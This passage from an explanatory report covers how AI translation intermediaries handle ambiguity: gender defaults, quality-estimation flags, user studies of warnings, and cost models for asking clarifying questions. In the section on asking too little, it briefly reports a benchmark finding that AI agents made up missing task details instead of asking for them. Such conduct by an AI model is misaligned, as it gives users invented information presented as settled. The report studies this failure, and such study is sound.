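Some developers responded by showing the alternatives. In 2018 Google Translate began to give both a feminine and a masculine translation for some short phrases. *Gender, names and other mysteries* notes that this approach depends on the user interface, and it gets harder when a sentence mentions several people. *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation* (2024) describes a system that handles these sentences by producing a single translation in which each gendered phrase contains both forms and is linked to the person it describes. The system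 can then derive any combination by choosing one form for each person. A sentence about a child and a judge has four versions, and adding a third person makes eight. A screen could show one sentence with a switch for each person, but listening to a voice read out all eight versions would be tedious.

Recent models still mostly guess gender. *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on translation into Italian, Spanish, French and German. The test used 1,582 pairs of sentences that differed only in "he" or "she", plus versions with neutral pronouns such as "they". A model got a pair right only if it used the correct gender in both sentences.

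| Model | Pairs translated correctly | Masculine forms when the gender was open |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (general model) | 13–20% | 81–87% |
| TowerInstruct (Llama 2 tuned for translation) | 33–47% | 73–78% |
| Gemma 2 (general model) | 10–24% | 84–87% |
| GemmaX2 (Gemma 2 tuned for translation) | 43–72% | 69–78% |
| TowerPlus (Gemma 2 tuned for translation) | 64–87% | 89–93% |

The ranges cover the four target languages. TowerPlus was the best at using a pronoun when there was one, but also the most likely to choose the masculine when there wasn't. So teaching a model to use context doesn't teach it what to do when the context doesn't indicate gender. Tuning can still make a model less likely to default to the masculine. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) found that TowerInstruct used feminine forms for about 25 percent of people whose gender was unspecified, compared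 with about 15 percent for the untuned model.

Manna and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the translation models. They switched off up to 20 attention heads, the components that let a model draw on other words in the text, choosing those that responded most to the pronoun. The models then became worse at producing feminine forms, while masculine forms were largely unaffected. This is consistent with the models using the masculine by default and needing a "she" to switch to the feminine.

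These are fairly small research models, with 7 or 9 billion parameters, and leading assistants may do better. But when the researchers gave ChatGPT one of the pairs in July 2026, it made the housekeeper a woman both times, even though one sentence called the housekeeper "he". One example doesn't give an error rate, but it shows that ChatGPT can still follow the old stereotypes.

Overall, though, stereotypes seem to matter less than a general bias toward masculine forms. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) tested translation out of Basque, which has no grammatical gender. Every system favored masculine forms for neutral job titles. The strength of the bias varied by occupation, but it only partly reflected the real proportions of men and women.

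In a note about one particular customer, staff will read the masculine *agotado* as saying that the customer is a man. Spanish and Italian speakers have traditionally used the masculine for people whose gender they don't know, but that supports a masculine default in a sentence about doctors in general, not in a note like this.

### What a flag can look like

The intermediary can flag doubt in several ways, which differ in who sees the flag and what that person can do about it. The examples below use the supplier's "next Friday".

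| Form of flag | Example | Who receives it | What that person can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two renderings | "We'll deliver on Friday 11 December / Friday 18 December", marked as alternatives | The buyer | Plan for both dates or ask the supplier |
| Hedge in the message | "We'll deliver around Friday 11 December" | The buyer, who will probably think the supplier is hedging | Very little, since the 18th isn't mentioned |
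| Note in the intermediary's own voice | "Translator's note: this could mean 11 or 18 December" | The buyer, and the supplier if both are present and can understand it | The buyer can ask, and the supplier can answer at once |
| On-screen mark | A coloured line under "11 December" | Whoever is looking at the screen | See where the doubt is, but not what the other date is |
| Original wording alongside | The supplier's "next Friday" under the translation | The buyer | Check it, if the buyer reads the supplier's language |

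Most flags go to the recipient, who can wait or ask but usually can't settle the question. The speaker could easily settle it, so when both people are in the room, a spoken note works best if the AI gives it in both languages. When they write to each other, the AI can copy the sender on the note.

Sperber and colleagues suggest that a machine could display information on a screen while it speaks, or use sounds other than speech to report a problem. A beep is a brief interruption, but a patient who hears one learns only that something may be wrong with one of the last few sentences, and has to ask what it was.

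Showing the original wording is easy, but by itself it does little for someone who can't read it. Visitors in the museum study had the Spanish in front of them the whole time. The original is more useful later, for example if the buyer and the supplier argue in January about a missed delivery. Anyone who reads both languages can then see that the supplier never named a date.

A hedge is the easiest way for a system that speaks to flag doubt, because it takes one word and interrupts nothing. But it is also the only kind of flag that can change what the speaker seems to have said, because the listener may take the system's doubt for the speaker's. Two examples from Sperber and colleagues show the difference. In the first, a speaker says "I think it was a 10 or 12 percent" increase, and the interpreter says "approximately 10 to 12 percent", which is accurate because the speaker was unsure. In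 the second, the audio is poor, and the interpreter reports some kind of percentage increase "that I am unsure of", which makes clear that the doubt is the interpreter's.

Suppose a seller firmly offers 500 units, but a passing lorry drowns out part of the number. A machine that says "approximately 500 units" makes the offer sound loose, and the buyer may ask for a guarantee that the seller thinks they have already given. A hedge like this also doesn't suit most ambiguities. If a delivery is either on the 11th or a week later, or a patient might mean either grandmother, a hedge doesn't tell the listener that there are two possibilities.

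### How a system decides when to flag

Many proposals rely on quality estimation, in which a model takes a source sentence and its translation and scores how good the translation is, without a correct translation to compare it with. Developers usually train the model on translations that people have rated. In Fantinuoli's illustration, the system hedges or leaves words out when this score falls below 0.6.

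A single cut-off is easy to build, but it can miss ambiguity because quality estimation only measures how good a translation is. When the source is ambiguous, two translations with different meanings can both be good and score well above 0.6.

The scores also favour some readings over others. *Watching the Watchers* (Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues, 2024) tested eleven quality estimation methods on pairs of professional translations that differed only in gender, where the English left the gender open. Most methods gave the masculine version a higher score. If developers used one of these methods to filter training data, the use the paper had in mind, a cut-off of 0.8 would keep 75 percent of the masculine Italian sentences but only 63 percent of the feminine ones. A relay that used the same cut-off to trigger warnings would flag 25 percent of the masculine sentences and 37 percent of the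 feminine ones, although both versions are equally justified.

Most of the methods also scored gender-neutral wording lower than gendered wording. A system that avoided guessing could therefore set off more warnings than one that guessed.

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *FairQE*, found the same preferences in newer methods and tried to correct them. Their system first looks for words in the source that may force a choice of gender in the translation. It then writes feminine, masculine and neutral versions and scores each one. If the source leaves the gender open, the versions should score the same, so the gap between the highest and lowest score is a measure of bias:

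$$b=\max(Q)-\min(Q)$$

where $Q$ is the set of scores. The bigger the gap, the more the system relies on a language model's own judgement of the translation instead of the original score. The weight it gives to that judgement is

$$w=\frac{5b}{1+5b}$$

when the source contains only open genders. A gap of 0.04 makes $5b$ equal to 0.2 and gives the language model a weight of about 17 percent. A gap of 0.2 raises this to 50 percent.

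The correction was only partly effective. With one common method, feminine Spanish translations scored 99.5 percent as high as masculine ones, up from 98.3 percent. Neutral translations still scored slightly below gendered ones in all three languages tested.

For an intermediary, the first step of this system is more useful than the final score. That step checks whether the source leaves open something the translation has to settle, and it can work even when the translation model is confident. A developer could write similar checks for expressions like "next Friday" or "ton", but they would only find the kinds of ambiguity the developer had thought of.

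### Noise is not ambiguity

A low score can mean that a door slammed while the speaker was talking, that the model has seen very little Burmese, or that the sentence has two readings. *Disentangling Uncertainty in Machine Translation Evaluation* (2022) separates uncertainty caused by noisy data, such as inconsistent human ratings, from uncertainty caused by the model's lack of knowledge. Staliūnaitė and colleagues say that existing methods don't distinguish randomness in the data from real ambiguity, which is a normal feature of language rather than a defect in the input.

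Different causes of doubt need different responses. The speaker can repeat a sentence lost to noise, but repeating "next Friday" won't settle the date. If the model doesn't know the language well, the parties may need a human interpreter. A useful flag therefore gives the reason for the doubt, such as "I may have misheard the number" or "this could mean either date".

We can look for ambiguity directly by having a model translate the same sentence many times and checking whether the meaning changes. Staliūnaitė and colleagues took 128 translations of each test sentence. For one of their measures, they grouped the translations by the gender given to the person in question, then used entropy, as Nahum and colleagues did, to measure how evenly the translations were split.

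A system that flags only when its own translations disagree would miss many ambiguous sentences, because models aren't always unsure when they should be. Staliūnaitė and colleagues found that models that handled clear sentences accurately were not necessarily uncertain about ambiguous ones. In one example, about a protester, the translation models tended to be uncertain when a "she" settled the gender and to favour the masculine when nothing did, the opposite of what they should do. The study used two older translation systems, OPUS-MT and M2M100, but *ConGA* also reports high confidence in masculine guesses from more recent models.

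### Do warnings help people decide?

Researchers have mostly tested warnings on people who send a translation they can't read. One popular method is back-translation, in which a machine translates the result back into the sender's language. In *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021) found that this made people more confident in their translations but didn't improve the translations.

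Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, compared back-translation with quality estimation. They showed 65 doctors who knew no Chinese 28 sentences from emergency department discharge instructions, with Google's Chinese translations. The doctors first decided without help whether to give each translation to a patient who reads only Chinese. Then 35 of them saw a back-translation, and the other 30 saw one of three labels based on a quality estimate, from "consistent with the source" down to "preserves only some of the meaning".

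The labels improved the doctors' decisions overall. Their average score, which rewarded confident right answers and penalised confident wrong ones, rose from 11.2 to 19.6. With back-translation, it barely rose, from 7.9 to 8.6.

The result reversed for dangerous errors. When a sentence telling the patient how often to take two antibiotics was mistranslated into Chinese, 94 percent of the doctors who saw a back-translation correctly held back the translation, compared with 53 percent of those who saw a label. For "The orthopedic surgeons drained your knee", the figures were 91 and 37 percent.

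Back-translation can make people suspicious of good translations too, because translating the text back adds new errors. This may be why it did so well on dangerous sentences and so poorly overall. Doctors who reject more translations will catch more bad ones but also lose more good ones.

Back-translation can reveal a silent choice only when the speaker's own language can show it. If an AI turns "next Friday" into the Mandarin for "Friday 11 December", the supplier will see the date in the back-translation and can correct it. But *nainai*, which means a paternal grandmother, will probably come back as plain "my grandmother", so the patient will approve it.

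In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) tested four kinds of help on 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish. Each person saw 20 pieces of COVID-19 advice in English and Spanish and decided whether each Spanish translation was safe to share with a neighbour. Half of the translations were good enough.

| Type of help | Correct decisions | Right decisions changed to wrong ones | Wrong decisions left uncorrected |
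|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered from both versions | 77% | 8% | 15% |
| Back-translation | 72% | 7% | 21% |
| Written explanation by a language model | 69% | 13% | 18% |
| Highlighted errors | 65% | 10% | 26% |

The last two columns are shares of all decisions. In the best condition, a program wrote questions about the English text and answered each one once from the English and once from a back-translation of the Spanish, so people could see where the answers differed. Highlighting was the only help that did not significantly improve decisions, probably because it marked words in the Spanish text, which people couldn't read.

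People rated the written explanations and the question tables equally helpful, at an average of 4.39 out of 5, but the explanations led them to abandon correct answers more often. A developer who chose a type of warning based only on a satisfaction survey could easily pick a worse one.

These findings suggest that "this could mean 11 or 18 December" should help a buyer more than a coloured line under a date, because it gives the buyer two dates to compare. This is an inference, because none of these experiments tested a message that an informed reader could take either way. Mehandru and colleagues chose some sentences because they contained words with several meanings, such as "clonazepam bridge", where a "bridge" is a short course of medicine to cover a gap. The Chinese translation appeared to mention an actual bridge, but a doctor would know at once which meaning was right. These studies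 also tested senders, whereas the recipient of a relayed message may not have seen the original. Ki and colleagues point out that back-translation would not suit people who read only the target language.

### Missed errors, false alarms and ignored warnings

The quality estimates in the doctors' study rated some risky translations too high and some accurate ones too low. Bilingual doctors judged that nine of the 28 translations posed a moderate or greater risk. The system gave two of these its best label, five the middle label and only two the worst. It also gave less than the best label to five of the 15 accurate translations.

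A missed error can do more harm when an AI flags doubts than when it never does. Once a buyer knows that the AI marks doubtful dates, an unmarked date looks as if the AI has checked it. Ki and colleagues' highlighting tool displayed "AI did not detect any errors" when it found nothing. An intermediary that checks only dates and prices should tell both parties so.

The share of warnings that are false depends heavily on how common real problems are. Mehandru and colleagues cite an earlier study of discharge instructions in which about 2 percent of the sentences Google translated into Spanish and 8 percent of those it translated into Chinese posed a risk of significant harm. Suppose a detector catches 80 percent of harmful sentences and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others. In 1,000 Spanish sentences, it would catch 16 of the 20 harmful ones and raise 98 false alarms, so only 14 percent of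 its warnings would be right. In 1,000 Chinese sentences, it would catch 64 of 80 and raise 92 false alarms, so 41 percent would be right. Spanish speakers would therefore have much more reason to ignore the warnings, even though the detector's error rates are the same in both languages.

The experiments probably make warnings look more useful than they would be in daily work. About a third of the translations in the doctors' study were risky, and half of those in Ki and colleagues' study were unfit to share. People who see problems that often will take warnings seriously, but they may not if only one message in fifty has a real problem.

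Hospitals have had trouble with too many alerts from software that warns doctors about drug interactions. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 percent of drug safety alerts. Many of those overrides were reasonable because the alert didn't matter for that patient. But a doctor who dismisses dozens of pointless alerts in a shift can easily dismiss an important one.

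An intermediary can keep its warnings rare by flagging only ambiguities that would change what the recipient does. It should also state exactly what is in doubt. A notice under every message that translations may contain errors doesn't identify which date the buyer should check, though it may help the company that runs the AI handle complaints.

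## Asking the speaker, and when it is worth the interruption

When people don't follow something in a conversation, they usually ask about it. Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, studied informal conversations between family and friends in 12 languages, including Italian, Lao and Argentine Sign Language. In 48.5 hours of talk, they found 2,053 cases in which a listener signalled a problem so that the speaker could fix it. Ninety-five percent of these began within about four minutes of the previous one.

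Listeners in every language used the same three kinds of question, which made up 92 percent of cases.

| Kind of question | Example from conversation | The same kind, for "next Friday" |
|---|---|---|
| Open request | "Huh?" | "Sorry, what was that?" |
| Restricted request | "Who?" | "Which Friday?" |
| Restricted offer | "She had a boy?" | "You mean the 18th?" |

Listeners generally asked the most specific question they could. The researchers estimate that listeners chose an open request 39 percent of the time in ordinary conditions, but 78 percent when there was noise. If an open request didn't solve the problem, they usually asked a more specific question.

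A specific question takes the listener more words but saves the speaker work. "Huh?" makes the speaker repeat everything, while "You mean the 18th?" needs only a yes. On average, the question and answer together were about as long as the remark they clarified.

An AI intermediary can do the same. If it understood everything in the supplier's message except the date, it should ask about the date instead of writing "Please clarify your message." But its questions may cause longer delays than questions between friends at a table, because a supplier can take hours to answer an email. According to *Suspending the next turn as a form of repair initiation*, people prefer to avoid such questions even in face-to-face talk because they halt the conversation.

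A buyer who receives "Friday 11 December" has no reason to ask which Friday, so only the intermediary can start the repair.

### What a good question has to do

*What Is a Clarification?* sets three conditions for a good clarification. It means a restatement that removes an ambiguity, not a question, but the conditions are easy to extend. Its example is "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?", which has one answer for the 1967 film and another for the 2016 film. Let $W(x)$ be the set of correct answers to an ambiguous question $x$. A restatement $c$ must have exactly one answer, $y_c$, and that answer must belong to the original set:

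$$y_c\in W(x)$$

The paper calls the first condition uniqueness and the second faithfulness. Under the third, answer equivalence, two restatements count as the same if they have the same answer, however different their wording.

A good clarifying question should lead the speaker to a restatement that meets these conditions. "Do you mean this Friday or next Friday?" fails on uniqueness, because the supplier can answer "next Friday", which is still ambiguous. "Thursday the 10th or Friday the 11th?" fails on faithfulness, because the supplier never mentioned a Thursday. "Friday 11 or Friday 18 December?" meets the conditions.

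An intermediary often has no answers to compare for the third condition, but it can treat two readings as the same if the recipient would act the same way on both. If the buyer's warehouse is open every Friday and nobody is waiting for the goods, the AI has little reason to ask.

*What Is a Clarification?* also offers a way to find the possible readings. A model lists every answer it can think of, restates the question to fit each one, and then answers each restatement from scratch. It keeps an answer only if its restatement reliably produces that answer again. This removed many invented answers and usually lost few real ones. If one answer is left, the system gives it. If several are left, it asks for clarification, and if none are left, it declines to answer.

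That rule would make an intermediary ask too often, because it depends on how many readings are possible and not on how likely each one is. A reading with a 1 percent chance of being right would trigger a question just as a 50 percent one would.

### A translation system that asks first

*Interactive-Chain-Prompting* (Pilault, Garcia and colleagues, 2023) describes an early translation system that asks about an ambiguity before translating. One instance of PaLM, a Google language model, read an English sentence and asked a question about it. A second instance played the user and answered from the surrounding text, which the first didn't have. The first then translated the sentence into Spanish, French, German or Japanese.

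In one test sentence, someone says a man has read "it" to them so often that they know it by heart. The surrounding text showed that "it" was a postcard, a feminine noun in Spanish. Other sentences contained a "you" that could be formal or informal, or a word with several meanings.

| Method | Correct formality | Correct gender for "it" |
|---|---|---|
| Ask, then translate | 67–72% | 73–77% |
| Translate with the surrounding text | 60–65% | 67–69% |
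| Translate the sentence alone | 61–63% | 61–66% |
| Google Translate | 50–58% | 52–61% |

The ranges cover the four target languages. Asking worked better than giving the translator the surrounding text, even though the answers came from that same text. A specific question seems to have helped the model find the relevant detail. An intermediary could therefore try to answer its question from the earlier correspondence first, and ask the supplier only if it can't.

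Even when it asked a question, the system got the formality wrong about three times in ten. PaLM is old and current models would probably do better, but a clear answer doesn't guarantee a correct translation. The simulated user was also easier to question than a real one, since it always replied and had the relevant text in front of it. Because Pilault and colleagues chose ambiguous sentences, their results don't show whether the system would also ask about clear ones.

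### What people don't bother to ask

People often ask for clarification, but seldom because a phrase has two possible meanings. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) examined 100 written conversations from a building game in Minecraft. One player, the architect, could see the target structure and gave instructions to the other, the builder, who placed the blocks. The players asked 182 clarification questions and 218 confirmation questions. Experts had marked 40 references in the conversations as ambiguous, such as a "that" which could refer to two things. The researchers found only one clarification question near any of these references.

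Many of these ambiguities were harmless. When an architect says "that's perfect", the builder doesn't need to know exactly what "that" covers. Other ambiguities caused extra work. In one game, the architect mentioned "the previous one", the builder guessed, and the architect had to write "not the one you just placed". When the researchers gave a language model the same conversation up to that point, it asked which of two possible places the architect meant.

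The models asked about ambiguous references more often than people did, but less often about the task itself. Human builders often tried to anticipate the instructions with questions like "Are we repeating the structure?" Models that reasoned before answering asked more questions, and more relevant ones, though only one person judged the relevance.

Guessing makes sense for the builders in this game because a wrong guess misplaces a few blocks and the architect sees it immediately. If an intermediary guesses wrong, neither party can see the mistake, so it has a reason to ask more often than people do in direct conversation.

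### Asking too little

Models often recognise an ambiguity and still don't ask about it. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 trivia questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60 to 80 percent of the ambiguous ones. When given the questions to answer, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5 percent of them.

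Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made the models even less likely to ask. The passages helped them find an answer but didn't indicate which question the person had in mind. The same could happen to an intermediary with a long file of correspondence, which may contain a lot about deliveries without settling what was meant about this one.

Su and Cardie tested models from the GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 generation and earlier, so their percentages may not hold for current models. The same tendency appears in *AgentAbstain* (2026), which describes a benchmark where ten models asked too little, increasingly so as conversations got longer. It also reports that AI agents tended to make up missing task details instead of asking for them.

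### Asking too much

Asking more questions doesn't necessarily make a model more helpful. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models on customer-service and shopping tasks where simulated customers revealed their preferences only when asked. In the telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 asked an average of 5.7 questions and scored 5.5 points higher than when it asked none, while GPT-6 Astra asked an average of 1.6 and scored 31.9 points higher.

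The researchers then limited how many questions a model could ask. They measured the burden on the user's attention by counting each question once and adding a penalty if it was hard to read or not worth asking.

| Limit | Reduction in attention cost | Share of the gain from asking that remained |
|---|---|---|
| One question | 73% | 49% |
| Two questions | 52% | 71% |
| Three questions | 36% | 80% |

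Simply telling the models to ask sparingly reduced the cost by only 16 percent.

Two annotators also compared pairs of conversations with the same number of questions. They tended to find a conversation more tiring when its questions were less worth asking, such as when an agent asked for something it could have looked up. The length of the questions did little to predict which conversation would seem more tiring. An intermediary should therefore remember earlier answers. If the supplier has already explained that "next Friday" always means the Friday of the following week, asking again later wastes their time.

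A limit on questions can also hide an AI's failure to ask the right ones. It may annoy a customer with three needless questions and still not ask about the one thing that matters. In the shopping tasks, each customer had about seven unstated requirements on average, and even models with no question limit uncovered only 31 percent of them.

Even a useful question can have a hidden drawback. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an AI assistant for everyday decisions such as buying earbuds or planning a trip. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. Each person then judged three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement that was still on the screen.

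People who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing a recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They accepted 52 percent of the faulty recommendations unchanged, while the others accepted 39 percent. They also accepted more of the good ones, so they seem to have become less critical in general. Because the assistant used their answers, its recommendations also suited them better, which may explain part of the difference.

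The effect was strongest when the mistake was close to the subject of the question. In one task, the assistant asked whether people wanted to install a smart lock themselves. It could then recommend a lock that they could install themselves, as requested, but that would arrive in two weeks when they needed it within one. People accepted 60 percent of recommendations with this kind of mistake, compared with 43 percent when the mistake concerned something the assistant hadn't asked about.

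A supplier who has just answered a question about the delivery date may approve the final message too quickly and miss that the AI has changed "by noon" to "after noon". If an intermediary shows speakers its version for approval, it should highlight everything it had to interpret, not only the part they just discussed.

### A comparison of costs

Whether to ask depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose the AI has a 90 percent chance of being right about which Friday the supplier means. If it is wrong and nobody notices in time, the mistake costs $L$. The unit is the small bother of reading a one-line note, so flagging costs 1. Suppose also that a flag prevents half the errors, because some buyers will check the date and others won't. A question costs 4, for the supplier's time and the buyer's wait, and prevents nine errors in ten. The expected costs are

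$$\text{silent resolution}=0.1L$$

$$\text{flagging}=1+0.5\times0.1L=1+0.05L$$

$$\text{asking}=4+0.1\times0.1L=4+0.01L$$

| Cost of an uncorrected error | Silent resolution | Flagging | Asking | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (printer paper arrives a week late) | 1 | 1.5 | 4.1 | Silent resolution |
| 40 (two workers wait around for a morning) | 4 | 3 | 4.4 | Flagging |
| 100 (a hired crane stands idle) | 10 | 6 | 5 | Asking |

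Flagging becomes cheaper than silence when $0.1L=1+0.05L$, which gives $L=20$. Asking becomes cheaper than flagging when $1+0.05L=4+0.01L$. This means that $0.04L=3$, so $L=75$.

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real intermediary. Asking is the most disruptive option at the start but leaves the fewest errors, so it is worthwhile only when errors are serious or likely. If the AI's reading were 30 percent likely to be wrong instead of 10 percent, the switching points would fall to about 7 and 25.

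The idea of weighing a question against its cost is older than language models. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) traces it to design principles by Eric Horvitz, which recommended using dialogue to settle the most important uncertainties while taking its costs into account. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply a general version to language models:

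$$\text{VoI}(q)=\sum_y p(y\mid q,b)\,V(b_y)-V(b)$$

Let $b$ be the AI's current beliefs and $V(b)$ the expected value of the best action it can take given them. For each possible answer $y$ to a question $q$, the AI updates its beliefs to $b_y$ and calculates $V(b_y)$. It averages these values, weighted by how likely each answer is, and subtracts $V(b)$ to get $\text{VoI}(q)$, the value of asking. The AI asks the question if $\text{VoI}(q)$ is greater than the value lost by interrupting the speaker.

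In the delivery example, asking reduces the expected loss from $0.1L$ to $0.01L$, so the question is worth $0.09L$. This exceeds the cost of asking, 4, when $L$ is above about 44. This threshold is lower than 75 because the rule compares asking only with acting at once and leaves out flagging. A voice-only system with no good way to flag should therefore start asking at 44, while one that can show notes should flag from 20 and ask from 75.

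The rule is sound, but a language model has to estimate everything that goes into it. Dong and colleagues tested it on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty for asking. Zhang and colleagues got worse results when they adapted it to customer service. It didn't reduce the demand on attention, and with three GPT models under the same limits, it chose less valuable questions than the models did without it. Their adaptation may have been at fault, but a developer shouldn't assume that a good formula will make up for poor estimates.

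### When the assumptions fail

The comparison assumes that the AI can accurately estimate how likely it is to be wrong. Suppose it estimates that its reading is 98 percent likely to be right when the true figure is 90 percent, and a mistake would mean a loss of 90. It calculates an expected loss of 1.8 for staying silent about the ambiguity, 1.9 for flagging it and about 4.2 for asking, so it stays silent. The true expected losses are 9, 5.5 and 4.9, so it should have asked.

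Su and Cardie's results suggest that models can either miss ambiguity or see it where there is none. Most of their models called many clear questions ambiguous, which would lead to needless requests for clarification. GPT-4, by contrast, correctly classified roughly 90 percent of the clear questions but recognised at most 27 percent of the ambiguous ones.

A developer can check calibration by recording how often speakers confirm the reading the AI rated most likely. But if the AI asks only when it is unsure, the records will contain no cases where it was confident and wrong. It would also need to ask occasionally when it is confident, perhaps during a trial period when users have agreed to extra questions.

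The second assumption is that the AI can reach the speaker. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* found that Reddit users often start repairs that nobody completes. Suppose the supplier answers only half the time, and the AI flags the message when no answer comes. The expected cost of asking becomes $4.5+0.03L$, which is lower than that of flagging only when $L$ is above 175. This calculation excludes the cost of the delay.

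The AI can avoid most of the delay by immediately sending the buyer the message with the date flagged as uncertain, and asking the supplier at the same time. The buyer can then put off hiring the crane. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) points out that an agent can keep working while it waits for an answer. It also considers agents that work on different tasks but share one person's attention. If the supplier has twenty buyers, each question delays answers to the other buyers, so it is worth searching the order records first.

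The third assumption is that the answer is honest and clear. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) notes that most research on clarifying questions has assumed cooperative users, while real replies can be vague, contradictory or wrong. A supplier who reads quickly may answer "Yes, Friday." If questions prevented seven errors in ten instead of nine, asking would cost $4+0.03L$ and would not be better than flagging until $L$ reached 150.

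A question also lets the speaker change the message. Suppose the supplier meant the 11th, but has since learned that the van is being repaired. When the AI asks, the supplier answers "the 18th". The AI should relay the 18th, because that is the date the supplier is now promising. But it shouldn't tell the buyer that the supplier meant the 18th all along, since it doesn't know that.

Finally, adding up the time and money at stake ignores who bears each part. The supplier spends time answering the question, while the buyer reads the flag and pays for the idle crane. An AI that considered only the supplier would never ask unless a mistake was likely to lead to a complaint against the supplier, while one that considered only the buyer would ask about nearly everything that mattered. Whose time and money the AI should count depends on whom it works for.

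People in ordinary conversation seem to consider the other person's effort as well as their own. Dingemanse and colleagues point out that a selfish listener would always say "Huh?" and leave the speaker to do the work. An intermediary can likewise do more of the work itself. When a date is ambiguous, for example, it can find the two possible dates and offer them in a question that the speaker can answer in one word.

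### When there is no time to ask

Simultaneous interpreters talk while the speaker is still talking. Sperber and colleagues report average delays of two to five seconds. At a normal rate of about 150 words a minute, a ten-second exchange with the speaker would put the interpreter another 25 words behind, and interpreters who rush to catch up make more mistakes.

Stopping a speech also takes time from everyone listening. In the cost comparison, suppose we rate a question to a conference speaker at 40 instead of 4. Asking is then better than flagging only when we would rate a mistake at 975 or more. A wrong dose in a lecture to surgeons might justify interrupting, but few ambiguities would.

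An interpreter can sometimes wait a second or two, because the speaker's next few words may resolve the ambiguity. A machine can do this too, but Sperber and colleagues cite a warning that listeners may interpret pauses of more than two seconds as hesitation or missing words.

A machine can also use channels that a human interpreter in a booth doesn't usually have. It can continue in general terms ("later this month"), show the audience both possible dates, and send a written question to the session's chair, who can ask the speaker at the end without interrupting the speech. Fantinuoli proposes that machines should weigh the risk of an error against the delay in this way, and correct earlier output when they learn more. This is a design proposal, and it needs testing with an audience because the added notes could distract listeners.

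Live conversations between two people fall in the middle. A patient and a doctor who take turns already pause for the interpreter, so one short question adds little delay. The best time to ask is before translating the patient's sentence, since the doctor may start to reply as soon as the translation ends.

### Asking without steering the answer

The AI should offer the speaker the possible meanings instead of asking them to confirm one. "You mean the 18th?" is easiest to answer because it needs only a yes, but a busy or polite supplier may say yes without thinking. "The 11th or the 18th?" takes hardly any more effort and doesn't favour either date. Similarly, the AI should ask the patient whose grandmother had cancer "Your mother's mother or your father's mother?" and not "Your father's mother?"

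Doctors have similar trouble with "Do you understand?" *Interpreter-mediated diabetes consultations* notes that experts generally recommend asking patients to repeat back what they have understood, but none of the doctors in the study did so. When one doctor asked whether the patient had understood an explanation of how kidneys work, the interpreter answered "Mm" without translating the question. In another consultation, a son said his mother had understood, while she said nothing.

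An intermediary should prefer an answer that repeats the important detail, such as "the 18th", to a bare yes. It should also make sure the answer comes from the speaker. If a colleague in the supplier's office replies "probably the 18th", that is the colleague's guess about what the supplier meant, and the AI shouldn't relay it as confirmed.

The question shouldn't reveal which answer would be convenient. If the AI writes, "The buyer has hired a crane for the 11th. Did you mean the 11th?", the supplier may agree to a date they didn't mean. The supplier may well need to know about the crane, but the buyer should decide whether to tell them in a separate message. In a negotiation, a careless question could also expose one side's position.

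Offering alternatives works only when the AI knows what they are. If a patient mentions "some discomfort", asking "Is it sharp or dull?" draws attention to the type of pain and away from how bad it is or when it started. Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026), in *Let Me Clarify*, warn that too much guidance can steer people towards particular aspects of a vague description. Their system, which helps people define qualities such as "originality" in an essay, begins with open questions and makes suggestions later. An intermediary could start with "Can you describe the discomfort?" and offer alternatives only if the answer is still unclear.

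Holter and colleagues also observe that people may not know exactly what they mean until they see how someone else applies their words. A seller who writes "That would be very difficult" may not have decided whether to refuse. If the AI asks, "Is that a no, or are you open to an offer?", it pushes the seller to decide, and the buyer then receives a more definite answer than the seller had in mind. The AI can reduce this risk by adding "or haven't you decided yet?"

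### Telling the other party about the question

Rules for medical interpreters require them to tell everyone present when they ask for clarification. Research on consultations helps explain why. According to *Beyond the 'dyad'*, interpreted consultations need extra exchanges to clear up misunderstandings, and participants have unequal power over who speaks next, so some can go unheard. In *Semi-professional language mediators in patient-provider interactions in Germany*, people interviewed about interpreting in health care wanted mediators to resolve ambiguities, but said that a series of follow-up questions could cause tension. A doctor who hears an interpreter and a patient talk for a minute and then receives one sentence may reasonably wonder what else they said.

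In a spoken conversation, the AI can say in both languages, "I'm asking which grandmother you mean." This takes a few seconds, and the doctor may already know the answer from the patient's notes. In written messages, the AI can add the information when it relays the answer:

"We'll deliver next Friday." [Relay's note: I asked which date this meant. The supplier answered 18 December.]

The buyer can see from the note that the date came from the supplier and not from a guess. If the buyer and supplier disagree later, the note also shows what the supplier originally wrote and said when asked.

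Telling the recipient that the AI asked the speaker for clarification can have two drawbacks. Frequent notes become tiresome, just as frequent warnings do, though the AI can limit this by keeping each note short and asking only about things that matter. A note may also embarrass the speaker by suggesting that they write badly. Neutral wording such as "I asked which date this meant" helps because it presents the uncertainty as the AI's.

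An AI can tell the recipient that it asked the speaker a question without passing on the whole reply. If the supplier answers, "The 18th, because we've just lost our driver," the buyer needs the date, but the supplier may have meant the explanation only for the AI. The safest course is to tell the supplier, when asking, that the buyer will see the answer, so the supplier can leave out the explanation.

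## Ambiguity the speaker intends

Some speakers are unclear on purpose. A seller might answer a request for a discount with "That would be very difficult" to see what the buyer says next. An intermediary that clarifies this reply removes ambiguity the seller wanted to keep. By contrast, a supplier who writes "next Friday" wants the buyer to know the date, so asking which Friday helps them both.

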